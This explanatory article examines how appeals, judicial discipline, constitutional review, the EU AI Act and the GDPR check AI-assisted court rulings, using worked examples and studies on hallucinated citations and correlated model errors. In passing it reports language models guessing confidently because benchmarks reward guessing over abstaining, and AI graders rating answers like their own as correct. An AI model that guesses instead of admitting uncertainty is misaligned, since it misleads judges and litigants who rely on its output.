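# Appeals, judicial ethics and constitutional review as checks on AI-assisted court decisions

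## How AI enters a court decision and what can check it

An AI-assisted court decision is a ruling signed by a human judge for which an artificial intelligence system supplied a score, legal research, a summary, reasoning or text. The term covers two different technologies. Risk scores, which are statistical estimates of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court, were used in American bail and sentencing hearings well before chatbots existed. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, generate text in response to a written request, or prompt. Lawyers, litigants, court staff and judges have all started using them since late 2022.

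Both can be wrong, and a wrong ruling can deprive someone of their liberty or their children. Legal systems have ways of dealing with judges who err. A losing party can appeal to a higher court, and a disciplinary body can act against a judge who breaches professional duties. In constitutional review, a court tests a law, a practice or a ruling against constitutional rights. These checks predate AI, and how much they catch depends heavily on where in a case AI was used and whether anyone outside the judge's office can tell.

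### From arrest to judgment

In an imaginary federal criminal case in the United States, prosecutors charge a man with a drug offence. Within days a magistrate judge, who handles the early stages of federal cases, must decide whether he goes home or waits for trial in jail. The judge may already have a risk score. A court officer enters the man's age, charges and record, and a formula returns a number or a label such as "high risk". The formula is usually simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on these tools in *Man and Machine* and found that most of those in use rely on older statistical methods and that machine learning is rare. The Public Safety Assessment, one of the best known, adds up nine weighted factors. Its designers appear to have taken the weights from a regression and rounded them to whole numbers.

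In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, a risk tool computes a prediction f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age and prior convictions. The judge forms a prediction g(X, U, ε), where U is information the tool lacks, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as the judge's fatigue. The tool may therefore be more consistent and the judge better informed, but that alone does not settle who predicts better. One review they cite, of six pretrial tools, found AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73. An AUC of 0.7 means that if you pick one defendant who went on to fail and one who did not, the tool scores the first higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Someone must also choose the probability above which a person counts as "high risk", which is a value judgment that the judge at the hearing usually had no part in.

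Each side's lawyer then files a memorandum arguing from statutes and earlier cases, and either lawyer may have used a language model to find the cases or write the argument. In many courts the judge also asks the winning side to draft the ruling, called a proposed order. The draft includes whatever the lawyer's software put into it, and a busy judge may sign it with few changes. People without lawyers also file AI-written text. A Chicago judge quoted in MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* said that colleagues without law clerks lack the support to review such filings thoroughly.

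AI can also enter a decision through the judge's own office, known as chambers. Law clerks, often recent graduates, research the law and write first drafts, and student externs help them. Magistrate Judge Allison Goddard of California, who uses AI for some initial drafts of orders, warned in Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* that externs now arrive having learned to write with AI and may think chambers allow it. Judges also prompt the tools themselves. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) distinguishes asking a model what a word ordinarily means, asking it what the parties or drafters intended where a text is silent, and asking it to draft the decision. The first is like using a dictionary, while the last delegates the writing, but a reader of the ruling may have no way to tell which the judge did.

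Summaries of the record are probably safer for finding things in thousands of pages, but they can still tilt a draft. In *Judging AI*, the Texas federal judge Xavier Rodriguez (2025) describes trying a document tool on a voting-rights trial with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. He ran the drafting test only after publishing his own ruling on the claims. The tool used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic has long since superseded, to write 1,685 summaries and then a 12-page draft, of which two or three pages were relevant. The draft applied the legal test that the plaintiffs wanted. Rodriguez had chosen the same test, but he suspected that the tool chose it because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. If he is right, the volume of filings steered the draft, and a reader could not have seen this from the draft alone.

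If a jury convicts the man, the sequence starts again at sentencing, with a new score, new briefs and a new draft, and ends in the judgment.

### Assisted and automated decisions

A human still decides at every step of that case, whereas an automated decision takes effect without a human weighing the individual case. Court authorities have mostly tried to keep automated decisions out. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that interim guidance for federal courts cautions against delegating case decisions to AI. The guidance also recommends that users independently verify all AI output and states that they remain accountable for it. The Kerala High Court in India went further in July 2025 with a policy for district courts that bars generative tools from decision-making and legal reasoning altogether, according to *Data Governance for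 Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

eDiscovery Today's *The Judicious Judge’s Guide to Generative AI and LLMs* (2026) summarises advice from four American judges and a professor on which tasks judges may give to AI. They say judges may use it to summarise briefs or draft routine orders, but should not hand over credibility findings or the weighing of evidence. They also advise against opaque risk scores in bail and sentencing, although some courts have long relied on risk scores.

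The distinction between AI-assisted and automated decisions is clearer in principle than in practice. If a judge signs a clerk's AI-written draft without reading it, the order has a human signature, but no human has weighed the case, so it is in substance an automated decision. From outside, it looks the same as an order the judge worked through carefully, and an appeals court will normally presume that the judge did the work.

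### Why a language model invents a case

Fabricated authority is a case, quotation or legal rule that does not exist, or a real one given false content, cited as if genuine. A language model learns from text which strings of words are likely. It can easily learn the regular form of a legal citation, which has two names, a volume, a page and a year, but no pattern determines which names go with which numbers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that on arbitrary facts like these, a model with well-calibrated probabilities after its first stage of training will err at a rate roughly no lower than the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the facts appeared once, the model will err on roughly a fifth or more. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests that developers optimise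 for give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds a stated threshold t.

Language models are less likely to invent details about frequently cited cases. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) found no statistical reason for the first stage of training to make models hallucinate about facts that tend to appear more than once in the data. A landmark Supreme Court decision should therefore be fairly safe, but an obscure trial-court order, the kind a lawyer with an unusual problem looks for, should be much less so.

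Connecting the model to a legal database helps, but the model still has to produce an answer when the search misses the right case. Demir (2026) tested this in *Commit or Abstain?* with 1,670 passages from court opinions. For each passage, the options left out the correct description of the cited case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six text-generating models chose a wrong description in 38% to 86% of the passages. These were mostly inexpensive models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest systems may well do better.

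Newer models have not reliably made fewer citation errors. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight successive ChatGPT models on the same 92 legal drafting prompts. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% in GPT-3.5 to 1.23% in a mid-2024 model, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. The series stops in late 2025, so it does not cover this year's models. Wholly invented cases are also easier to catch than the subtler errors the paper describes, including altered quotations, wrong page numbers, and real cases cited for something they do not support, which someone can find only by reading the case.

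An invented case can enter a ruling when a lawyer cites it in a brief or proposed order, the opponent misses it, and the judge adopts it. Liu and colleagues point out that when the filer does not check, the work falls to opposing counsel, clerks and judges, who are poorly placed to do it. The case can also originate in chambers, in a draft by a clerk or the judge. No opposing lawyer then sees the text until the ruling is issued, so only the chambers' own review can catch the error earlier. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) reports that two federal judges acknowledged in October 2025 that AI-assisted drafts by their staff had skipped that review. "When judges do it, it becomes the law," the Louisiana appeals judge Scott Schlegel told the ABA Journal. That is somewhat overstated for a trial court, whose rulings generally bind only the parties, but the distinction makes no practical difference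 to someone in jail because of such a ruling.

### Who can start each check, and what it can do

The man's bail order might lead to several complaints, and no single body handles them all. To get out, he needs to appeal. A complaint that the judge signed an order citing a nonexistent case would go to a disciplinary body, which would consider duties such as competence and the supervision of staff. The National Center for State Courts' *AI & the courts* connects both duties to AI use. A civil liberties group might bring a constitutional claim that no defendant can contest a secret formula.

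| | Appeal | Judicial discipline | Constitutional review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | A party who lost, within a deadline | Usually anyone, by complaint; sometimes the disciplinary body itself | A party with a rights claim; in some countries also another court or a public body |
| What it examines | The ruling, on the record of the case | The judge's conduct | Whether a law, practice or ruling respects constitutional rights |
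| What it can order | Uphold or change the ruling, or vacate and remand (cancel it and send the case back for a new decision) | Warning, reprimand, suspension; in some systems removal | Strike down the law, stop or limit the practice, set aside the ruling |
| What it leaves alone | Errors that nobody appeals | The ruling, even if wrong | Ordinary mistakes that violate no constitutional right |

In the United States, appeal and constitutional review overlap because there is no separate constitutional court. A defendant usually raises a rights claim in an ordinary appeal, subject to the same deadlines and obstacles. In Germany, someone who has exhausted the ordinary courts can take a complaint to the Federal Constitutional Court. In both countries, the person affected needs to know that there is something to complain about.

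### How a higher court looks at one bail decision

Suppose the magistrate judge concludes that no release conditions would bring the man back for trial and orders him held. The order relies on his risk score, a finding that he missed a court date in 2021, and an earlier case about defendants with family abroad.

A defendant whom a magistrate judge orders detained cannot go straight to an appeals court. The magistrate judge's ruling is not "final" for purposes of appeal, as a federal appeals court explained in an opinion on FindLaw. Section 3145 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code instead lets the defendant ask the trial court to revoke or amend the order, and requires a prompt ruling. Prosecutors can do the same against a release order. The district judge considers detention afresh, which helps the defendant and is a kind of review most litigants never get.

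If he loses again, the appeals court applies a standard of review, a rule for how closely it examines each kind of finding by the lower court. It decides questions of law for itself, without deferring to the lower court. The appeals judges can look up whether the case about family abroad exists and whether the court in that case held what the order claims. Appeal is therefore better suited to catching fabricated legal authority than any other AI error, provided somebody checks the citation.

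An appeals court defers to the trial judge on facts and overturns a finding only if it is clearly wrong. If an AI summary says a man missed a court date but took that detail from another man's file, the court's docket may prove the error. If he did miss the date and the summary left out testimony that he was in hospital that day, the appeals judges may see a permissible reading of the evidence and let the finding stand. The usual justification for deference is that the trial judge saw and heard the witnesses. That justification is weaker when the judge worked from an AI summary, but the appeals court may never learn of the summary.

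On matters of discretion, such as how much weight the score deserves or whether an ankle monitor would be enough, the higher court asks only whether the choice was within a reasonable range. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, is very hard to detect under this standard because a judge who gave in to the score can write the same explanation as one who thought hard and agreed with it. Federal appeals courts differ in how they apply these standards to detention orders, and some review the orders more independently than others.

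He may stay in detention even if a higher court finds an error. Under the doctrine of harmless error, the court leaves a mistake uncorrected if it did not affect the outcome or a party's rights. If the case about family abroad is invented, but genuine cases support the same result and the other evidence of flight risk is strong, the court may well uphold detention. This avoids a pointless second hearing, but it also means that the appeals judges supply a legal basis that the first judge never gave. For a few kinds of error, such as a biased judge, courts use automatic reversal, which sets the ruling aside without asking whether the outcome would have changed.

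He may also have forfeited the right to complain, which happens when a party fails to raise an error in time. If his lawyer saw the score at the hearing and said nothing, a federal appeals court will generally step in only for an obvious error that affected his substantial rights and seriously damaged the fairness or reputation of the proceedings. The federal criminal rules protect a party who had no opportunity to object, as when the use of AI was hidden, but he must still find out about it before he can challenge it.

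The appeal record makes it difficult to challenge AI's role in a decision. It contains the filings, exhibits, transcripts and orders, and appeals judges rarely look beyond it. It doesn't include a clerk's prompts, the model's replies or the discarded drafts. It may include a risk score, but not the weights that produced it. Under the federal interim guidance, users should consider whether to disclose AI use, so the decision is largely left to the people whose work an appeal would examine. A defendant's challenge to pretrial detention also usually becomes moot once he pleads guilty or a jury reaches a verdict.

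### Fundamental rights and major public interest

His detention involves a fundamental right, a right that a constitution or human rights treaty guarantees against the state. Physical liberty is the clearest example, and others include the rights to a fair hearing, equal treatment, free speech, privacy and the vote. American constitutional lawyers sometimes use the term more narrowly, for rights that a government can restrict only if the restriction survives the strictest judicial scrutiny.

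"Major public interest" has no single legal definition, and press attention is a bad guide to it. The better test is whether the ruling will settle the rights or duties of many people who are not parties, or determine how officials may use public power across a class of cases. A challenge to a state's election law meets that test. So does a defendant's claim that a court's risk score is too secret to contest, because the ruling would apply to everyone the court scores. The defendant's own bail order does not meet it, although it may keep him in jail for months.

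## The right to appeal and the legal limits on automated judgment

An American statute allowed the defendant jailed before trial to ask a second judge to reconsider. The main treaty guarantees of an appeal would not have helped him, because they apply only after a criminal conviction and do not cover ordinary civil rulings. Separate European laws limit how far a machine may replace a judge, although most of the new duties for court software do not start until December 2027.

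### Who has a right to appeal

Article 14(5) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that most states have joined, gives everyone convicted of a crime the right to have a higher tribunal review the conviction and sentence "according to law". The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explained in its General Comment 32 (2007) that this phrase lets a state choose how the review works but not whether to offer one. The right also covers minor offences. A review does not satisfy the Covenant if it depends on the discretion of a judge or prosecutor, or if it ignores the facts. In *Gómez Vázquez v. Spain* (2000), the Committee found a breach because the Spanish Supreme Court could examine only the formal and legal aspects of a conviction. The higher court need not hold a new trial, but it must be able to look at the evidence.

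That requirement matters for AI errors of fact, such as a summary that omits a witness's testimony, because a court confined to legal questions could do little to correct them.

Europe's guarantee, Article 2 of Protocol No. 7 to the European Convention on Human Rights, is weaker than the Covenant's. It allows exceptions for minor offences, for people first tried by the country's highest court, and for people convicted on appeal after an acquittal. The Human Rights Committee treats the third exception as a breach of the Covenant, and the second as well unless the state has entered a reservation. Protocol No. 7 also leaves the grounds of review to national law, and in *Krombach v. France* (2001) the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may confine review to points of law. Germany and the United Kingdom have not ratified the protocol.

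Article 8(2)(h) of the American Convention on Human Rights gives people accused of crimes a right to appeal to a higher court and lists no exceptions. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has interpreted this right broadly. In *Herrera Ulloa v. Costa Rica* (2004), which concerned a journalist convicted of defamation, the court required that an appeal allow a comprehensive examination of the issues in the case. In *Barreto Leiva v. Venezuela* (2009), it applied the right even to a former official tried by the Supreme Court.

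The United States signed the American Convention but never ratified it. It ratified the Covenant but declared that people cannot enforce its main provisions directly in American courts. The US Supreme Court held in *McKane v. Durston* (1894) that the Constitution does not require a state to offer an appeal. American defendants therefore depend mostly on ordinary statutes, which a legislature can change.

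None of these provisions guarantees an appeal in an ordinary civil case. Under General Comment 32, Article 14(5) does not apply to civil suits or constitutional motions. Article 6 of the European Convention guarantees a fair hearing in civil cases but does not oblige states to set up appeal courts. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Delcourt v. Belgium* (1970) that if a state has such courts, their proceedings must be fair. A parent who loses custody or a tenant facing eviction must rely on national law, which usually provides an appeal but often restricts it for small sums. In France, a party generally cannot appeal a civil judgment on a claim of up to €5,000 and can challenge it only on points of law before the Court of Cassation.

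### Why an appeal needs reasons

A right to appeal is of little use to someone who cannot tell why they lost. The European Court of Human Rights has long interpreted Article 6 of the European Convention as requiring courts to give reasons, although the article does not mention them. In *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992), a Greek military appeal court convicted an air force officer of disclosing secrets and read out only a summary of its judgment. He had five days to appeal further but received the full text weeks later, and the next court rejected his appeal as too vague. The European Court found a violation because national courts must state their grounds clearly enough for a defendant to make proper use of an appeal. General Comment 32 also requires access to a reasoned written judgment and to other documents needed for the appeal, such as trial transcripts.

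The duty to give reasons does not require judges to answer every argument, but they must answer one that could decide the case. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), the European Court found a violation because a Spanish appeal court had ignored a tenant's argument that his landlord had sued too late. Under *Helle v. Finland* (1997), an appeal court may adopt the lower court's reasoning, provided that it has actually addressed the essential issues itself. The same condition should arguably apply to a judge who adopts an AI-generated draft, although *Helle* concerned reasons that other judges had written.

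Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, argue that the parties, through appeal courts, and the public must be able to scrutinize every step of a judicial decision. They also identify reasons an AI draft might fail that scrutiny. A judge must decide the case even where the law has a gap, so a drafting tool cannot leave the question open as a search tool could. Where the evidence is weak, the outcome may depend on which party had to prove the point, and the rules on who must prove what are often complex and unwritten. A draft that just picks the more likely account could ignore those rules.

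Written reasons can expose such an error, since a lawyer may notice that the judgment never mentions the burden of proof. But a language model can write a plausible justification for either outcome, so a well-reasoned judgment is weaker evidence that a judge thought the case through than it was when someone in chambers had to write it.

### Which court tools the AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets rules that certain tools must meet before courts use them. Annex III lists "high-risk" uses, and point 8(a) covers systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a specific set of facts. The text joins the two tasks with "and", but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat them as alternatives, so a system that helps with either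 is covered. The guidelines, published in draft in May, are not binding.

The EU AI Act permits high-risk tools subject to conditions. Recital 61, part of the Act's preamble, states that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a duty on its own, and no operative article of the Act forbids automated judgments outright. A tool also remains high-risk when a human signs the decision because, as the European Commission explains, classification depends on the tool's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change.

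Article 6(3) exempts some tools that would otherwise be high-risk. A developer can claim the exemption if the tool performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepares for an assessment that a human will make. Tools that profile people, by using personal data to evaluate traits such as reliability or likely behaviour, cannot be exempt. Developers decide whether their own tools qualify, which is a weakness, although the Commission requires them to interpret the exemption narrowly.

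The preparatory exemption covers indexing, searching and linking documents, but a tool that recommends an outcome in a particular case goes beyond preparation. The Commission gives software that drafts judgments as an example of a high-risk tool, including software for small claims, where appeals are often most restricted. A tool that analyses the facts of a case to suggest precedents is also high-risk, while a keyword search engine is not. A judge may use an exempt tool to polish the style of a finished judgment or to check whether a draft leaves factual questions unaddressed.

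Some of these distinctions are hard to defend if the aim is to catch errors. The draft leaves out software that reconstructs a timeline from the evidence, on the ground that it organises material without evaluating it. But a timeline that omits an event can mislead a judge just as a faulty summary can. The Commission also excludes speech-to-text tools from the category unless they do something further, such as selecting the key arguments, even though it acknowledges that transcription errors may affect fundamental rights.

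Point 8(a) may not cover two common sources of invented cases. It excludes tools for the parties' lawyers because a lawyer does not act on a court's behalf. It may also exclude a general chatbot, even when a judge uses it to write a ruling, because the developer did not intend it for courts. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its new provider and takes on all a provider's duties. It is unclear whether a single judge who pastes a case file into a chatbot has changed its intended purpose in this way.

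The Commission treats courts in criminal matters as law enforcement authorities too, so a risk-scoring tool that predicts reoffending can be high-risk under point 6, and it could not use the exemption because it profiles people. Article 5 bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. But the Act's definition of an AI system requires some capacity to infer outputs from inputs, beyond applying rules that people wrote, so a fixed-weight checklist such as the American Public Safety Assessment may not qualify.

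### What courts will have to do, and when

The Act divides duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the tool, and the deployer, here the court or court service that uses it.

| Provision | Who must act | What it requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the tool so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it | 2 December 2027 |
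| Article 26, use of the tool | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep logs for at least six months, tell people when it helps decide about them | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 27, rights assessment | Deployer, before first use | Identify who could suffer harm, how people will oversee the tool, and what happens if something goes wrong | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86, explanation | Deployer, on request | Explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but probably without effect yet |

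All these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Days before then, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the first three for Annex III systems. According to the preamble of the new law, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the delay was due to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Omnibus also reduces the paperwork for the rights assessment by letting a court refer to a data protection assessment it has already done.

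Courts that buy a system early have much longer to comply. If the system is on the market or in service before December 2027, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, although tools for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year of full effect, but the wait could be two years longer for an unchanged court tool.

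The date when Article 86 starts to apply is the hardest to establish. The article is in a later chapter that the Omnibus did not postpone, so its original date formally stands. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes court tools high-risk, was postponed. The transitional rule for older systems also applies to the whole Act, which should include Article 86. The better reading is that nobody can yet use Article 86 against a court, though a judge could disagree.

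When Articles 26 and 86 do apply, they could help losing parties in a way that appeals alone cannot, because a party would learn that the court had used AI and could ask what it did. Article 14 is less concrete. It sets no minimum time for reading a draft, and a judge who is able to override a tool may still not do so. Article 74 also limits enforcement by barring the authorities that supervise AI systems from interfering with judges acting in their judicial capacity. A regulator could therefore act against a defective tool but could not reopen the judgment.

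### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article exempts decisions that are needed for a contract, made with explicit consent, or authorised by a law that includes safeguards. Criminal courts generally come under a parallel directive, whose Article 11 prohibits such decisions when they harm the person, unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention.

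Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement were enough to avoid it, an organisation could have an employee approve whatever the computer produced. The EU Court of Justice addressed a version of this problem in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender, not the agency, had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Had the Court ruled otherwise, the applicant would have had no remedy, since the agency would have made no decision and the lender could not explain the score.

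The same argument could be made against a court risk score. A defendant would need data from many cases to show that judges nearly always follow the score. A government could reply that a judge has a legal duty to decide independently, whereas a bank may simply follow the score. SCHUFA did not settle whether that difference matters.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (February 2025), the Court of Justice decided what people can learn about such a score. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how a different input would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection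 authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The ruling would help a defendant facing a secret formula only if the use of the score counts as an automated decision.

Legislators may soon change these rules as well. The law firm Garrigues reported in July that a second omnibus law, which would amend the GDPR, was awaiting final approval. The Commission's original proposal included changes to Article 22.

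France has a stricter rule for courts, which dates to its 1978 data protection law. If a court decision involves assessing someone's conduct, it may not be based on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. The corresponding rule for other decisions applies only when automated processing is the sole basis, but the rule for courts has no such limit. A French judge who relied on a personality-based risk score could therefore break the law even after weighing other evidence. The rule does not cover tools that find cases or draft text without evaluating anyone.

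### A judgment signed after two minutes

Suppose a French family judge must decide where a child will live after the parents separate. The court service has bought a tool for this purpose. It reads the file and drafts the reasons and the order. The judge scrolls through the draft and signs it after two minutes.

The tool is high-risk under point 8(a), and no exemption applies. If the court did this today, the duties on oversight, use and rights assessment would not yet apply. Even once they do, the judge's hasty review might not breach any of them. Article 14 concerns how the provider built the tool, and the court service could satisfy Article 26 by assigning a trained judge and following the instructions. A two-minute review would clearly be a breach only if those instructions required a fuller one.

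Article 22 of the GDPR gives the losing parent a better argument. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities requires meaningful, not token, involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The judge had that authority and competence but apparently did not use them. If the judge only approved the draft, the decision was arguably automated in substance. SCHUFA supports that argument, although it concerned a score from a separate company and a consistent pattern of reliance, which one quick signature does not prove. The parent would also have to raise the point on appeal, because the GDPR gives data protection authorities no power to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity.

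Whether the French prohibition applies depends on what the tool did with the case file. It does not apply if the tool only summarised the arguments and drafted the order, but it probably does if the tool rated a parent's temperament or reliability from personal data, because a custody ruling often involves judging how a parent has behaved.

The judgment may look adequate under Article 6 of the European Convention. It contains reasons, and the parent can challenge them if they do not address a decisive argument or if they rely on a case that does not exist. The parent could also argue that Article 6 guarantees a decision by a tribunal and that no judge really made one, but the parent would have to prove how little the judge did.

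No treaty guarantees the parent an appeal, because this is a civil case, but French law provides one. For a criminal conviction, the Covenant and, subject to its exceptions, Protocol No. 7 would guarantee a review, and the directive would apply instead of the GDPR. In either case, the appeal court would see a signed judgment with reasons. Once Article 26 applies, the tool's logs might show when it produced the draft, and the court's system might show when the judge signed. The parent normally has one month to appeal, and nothing in the judgment would give them a reason to request either record.

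## The case for review by a second human court

The French parent has a month to appeal and little way of knowing how the judge reached the ruling. That is a problem for the main economic argument for appeals, which relies on what losing parties know. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Steven Shavell (1995) asked why a legal system should pay for a second court instead of spending the money on making the first one more accurate. He answered that better trials cost more in every case, while an appeals court sits only when somebody asks it to. If most people who appeal have received wrong rulings, a second court is a cheap way to correct mistakes.

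### What the losing party knows

Suppose that overturning a ruling is worth $40,000 to the losing party and an appeal costs $10,000. The appeals court reverses 60% of wrong rulings and, by mistake, 10% of correct ones. For someone with a wrong ruling, an appeal has an expected value of $24,000 before costs, so it is worth bringing. For someone with a correct ruling, the expected value is only $4,000, so it is not worth bringing. In general, appeals sort wrong rulings from correct ones when rG < c < qG, where G is the gain from reversal, c is the cost of appealing, and q and r are the chances of reversing a wrong and a correct ruling. A government can adjust c with fees or subsidies.

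The sorting fails if the parties can't tell whether a ruling is wrong. If 10% of rulings are wrong and a losing party has no further information, an appeal is worth 10% of $24,000 plus 90% of $4,000, or $6,000. That is less than it costs, so nobody appeals, including the people with wrong rulings.

AI errors vary widely in how easily the losing party can detect them. A lawyer who looks up an invented case will find that it doesn't exist. A party who heard a witness testify may notice that the judgment ignores the testimony, but not know that an AI summary left it out. If a judge simply deferred to a risk score, the defendant may see no sign of the error. Rules that require courts to disclose AI use would therefore give losing parties some of the knowledge that Shavell assumes they have.

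Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, objected that the model treats judges as automatons. If only litigants who were wrongly ruled against appeal, a rational appeals judge should reverse every time. Once litigants who lost correctly realise this, they will appeal too, and appeals will no longer separate wrong rulings from correct ones. Shavell had already suggested that procedural rules should tell appeals judges to ignore what the fact of an appeal implies, but Schwartz thought judges would have no incentive to comply. In his *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996), Shavell defended his assumption that appeals judges decide only on what happened at trial.

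Shavell probably has the stronger argument. Appeals judges do work from the trial record, and they don't treat an appeal as proof of error. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) reports that about three-quarters of American appeals fail.

### How many errors an appeal corrects

The share of errors that appeals correct is a × d, where a is the chance that someone appeals a wrong ruling and d is the chance that the review catches the error. Suppose a court issues 2,000 rulings in a year and 200 of them are wrong. If the losing parties appeal 15% of the wrong rulings, the higher court reviews 30 of them. If it catches the error in 80% of those, it corrects 24, or 12% of the wrong rulings. The other 176 stand, 170 because nobody appealed and six because the higher court missed the error.

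Better appeals judges would make little difference here. Even a perfect appeals court would correct only 30 of the 200 errors, up from 24, while doubling the appeal rate would raise the number corrected to 48.

If losing parties also appeal 5% of the 1,800 correct rulings, the court receives another 90 appeals, for a total of 120. Three-quarters of these appeals deserve to fail, which is similar to Shavell's American figure. The sorting still works to some extent, because the appeals contain 30 errors, while a random sample of 120 rulings would contain about 12. But a random sample has the advantage of including errors that nobody had noticed.

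The formula also leaves out a benefit. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of an appeal leads judges to make better decisions, even in cases that nobody appeals. The threat can also have the opposite effect, since a judge who expects a higher court to catch mistakes may take less care. Either way, it affects the judge and not the software. A judge who knows that the parties will check the citations has a reason to check them first, but has much less reason to reread the testimony behind a summary that the parties will never see.

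### When both courts make the same mistake

The 80% in that example assumes that the second court judges the case independently of the first. Suppose the first court caught 800 of 1,000 errors in briefs, summaries and drafts, and the 20% it missed led to the 200 wrong rulings. Suppose also that the appeals court misses 20% of errors and, for now, that someone appeals every wrong ruling. If the two courts' misses are independent, 20% of 20%, or 40 of the original 1,000 errors, get past both.

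More errors survive if the two courts' misses are correlated. When each court misses a share p of errors and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is p² + ρp(1−p). With p at 0.2 and ρ at 0.5, that share is 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%. The appeals court would still catch 80% of all 1,000 errors, but only 40% of those the first court missed. If losing parties appeal 15% of the wrong rulings, the correlation reduces the number corrected from 24 to 12.

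The two courts might well miss the same errors if both use the same model. Suppose a trial judge's draft relies on the model's wrong interpretation of a statute, and a clerk at the appeals court asks the same model whether that interpretation is right. The clerk will quite likely get the same wrong answer, which will seem to confirm the trial judge's interpretation.

Review by another company's model would be a limited check, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one-third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same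 answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others, which is closer to what an appeals court does. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it would have got wrong itself.

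Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a still higher figure, an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors that older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made on 568 forecasting questions. He gives the usual range for human forecasters as 0.1 to 0.3. But his measure probably exaggerates how far the models share weaknesses, because he defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. An event that nobody could have foreseen therefore pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Two people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if caution were the only weakness they shared.

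*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that models in this kind of research may agree more than expected because some questions are hard for everyone, so the amount of excess agreement depends on what the researcher counts as independence. None of these studies measured mistakes in court rulings, and the 0.5 above is only an illustration.

Human judges aren't independent of each other either. They have similar training, and both courts read the same record and often much the same arguments. The appeals court also defers to the trial judge on facts, which makes their decisions somewhat correlated by design. An appeal tribunal has even repeated invented cases itself. Independent review has therefore always been something of an ideal, and the realistic comparison is between two levels of correlation.

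Courts face a harder choice when the shared tool is also the best one. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can be the best choice for each organisation and still leave everyone worse off when they all adopt it, because they then fail together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the result. In the court example, suppose a better model cuts each court's misses from 20% to 15% but raises the correlation between their misses from zero to 0.5. If every wrong ruling is appealed, about 86 of the 1,000 errors now survive both courts, compared with 40 before, even though each court misses fewer errors on its own.

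With an appeal rate of 15%, however, the result reverses. Before the change, 176 errors remained. Afterwards, the first court misses only 150 and the appeals court corrects about ten, leaving about 140. On these numbers, independence matters more than accuracy only if losing parties appeal more than about half of all wrong rulings. Where few people appeal, a better tool in the trial court protects more people than an independent second court does. Legal systems could have both if trial courts used the better model and appeals judges checked its work by other means, such as reading the cited cases themselves.

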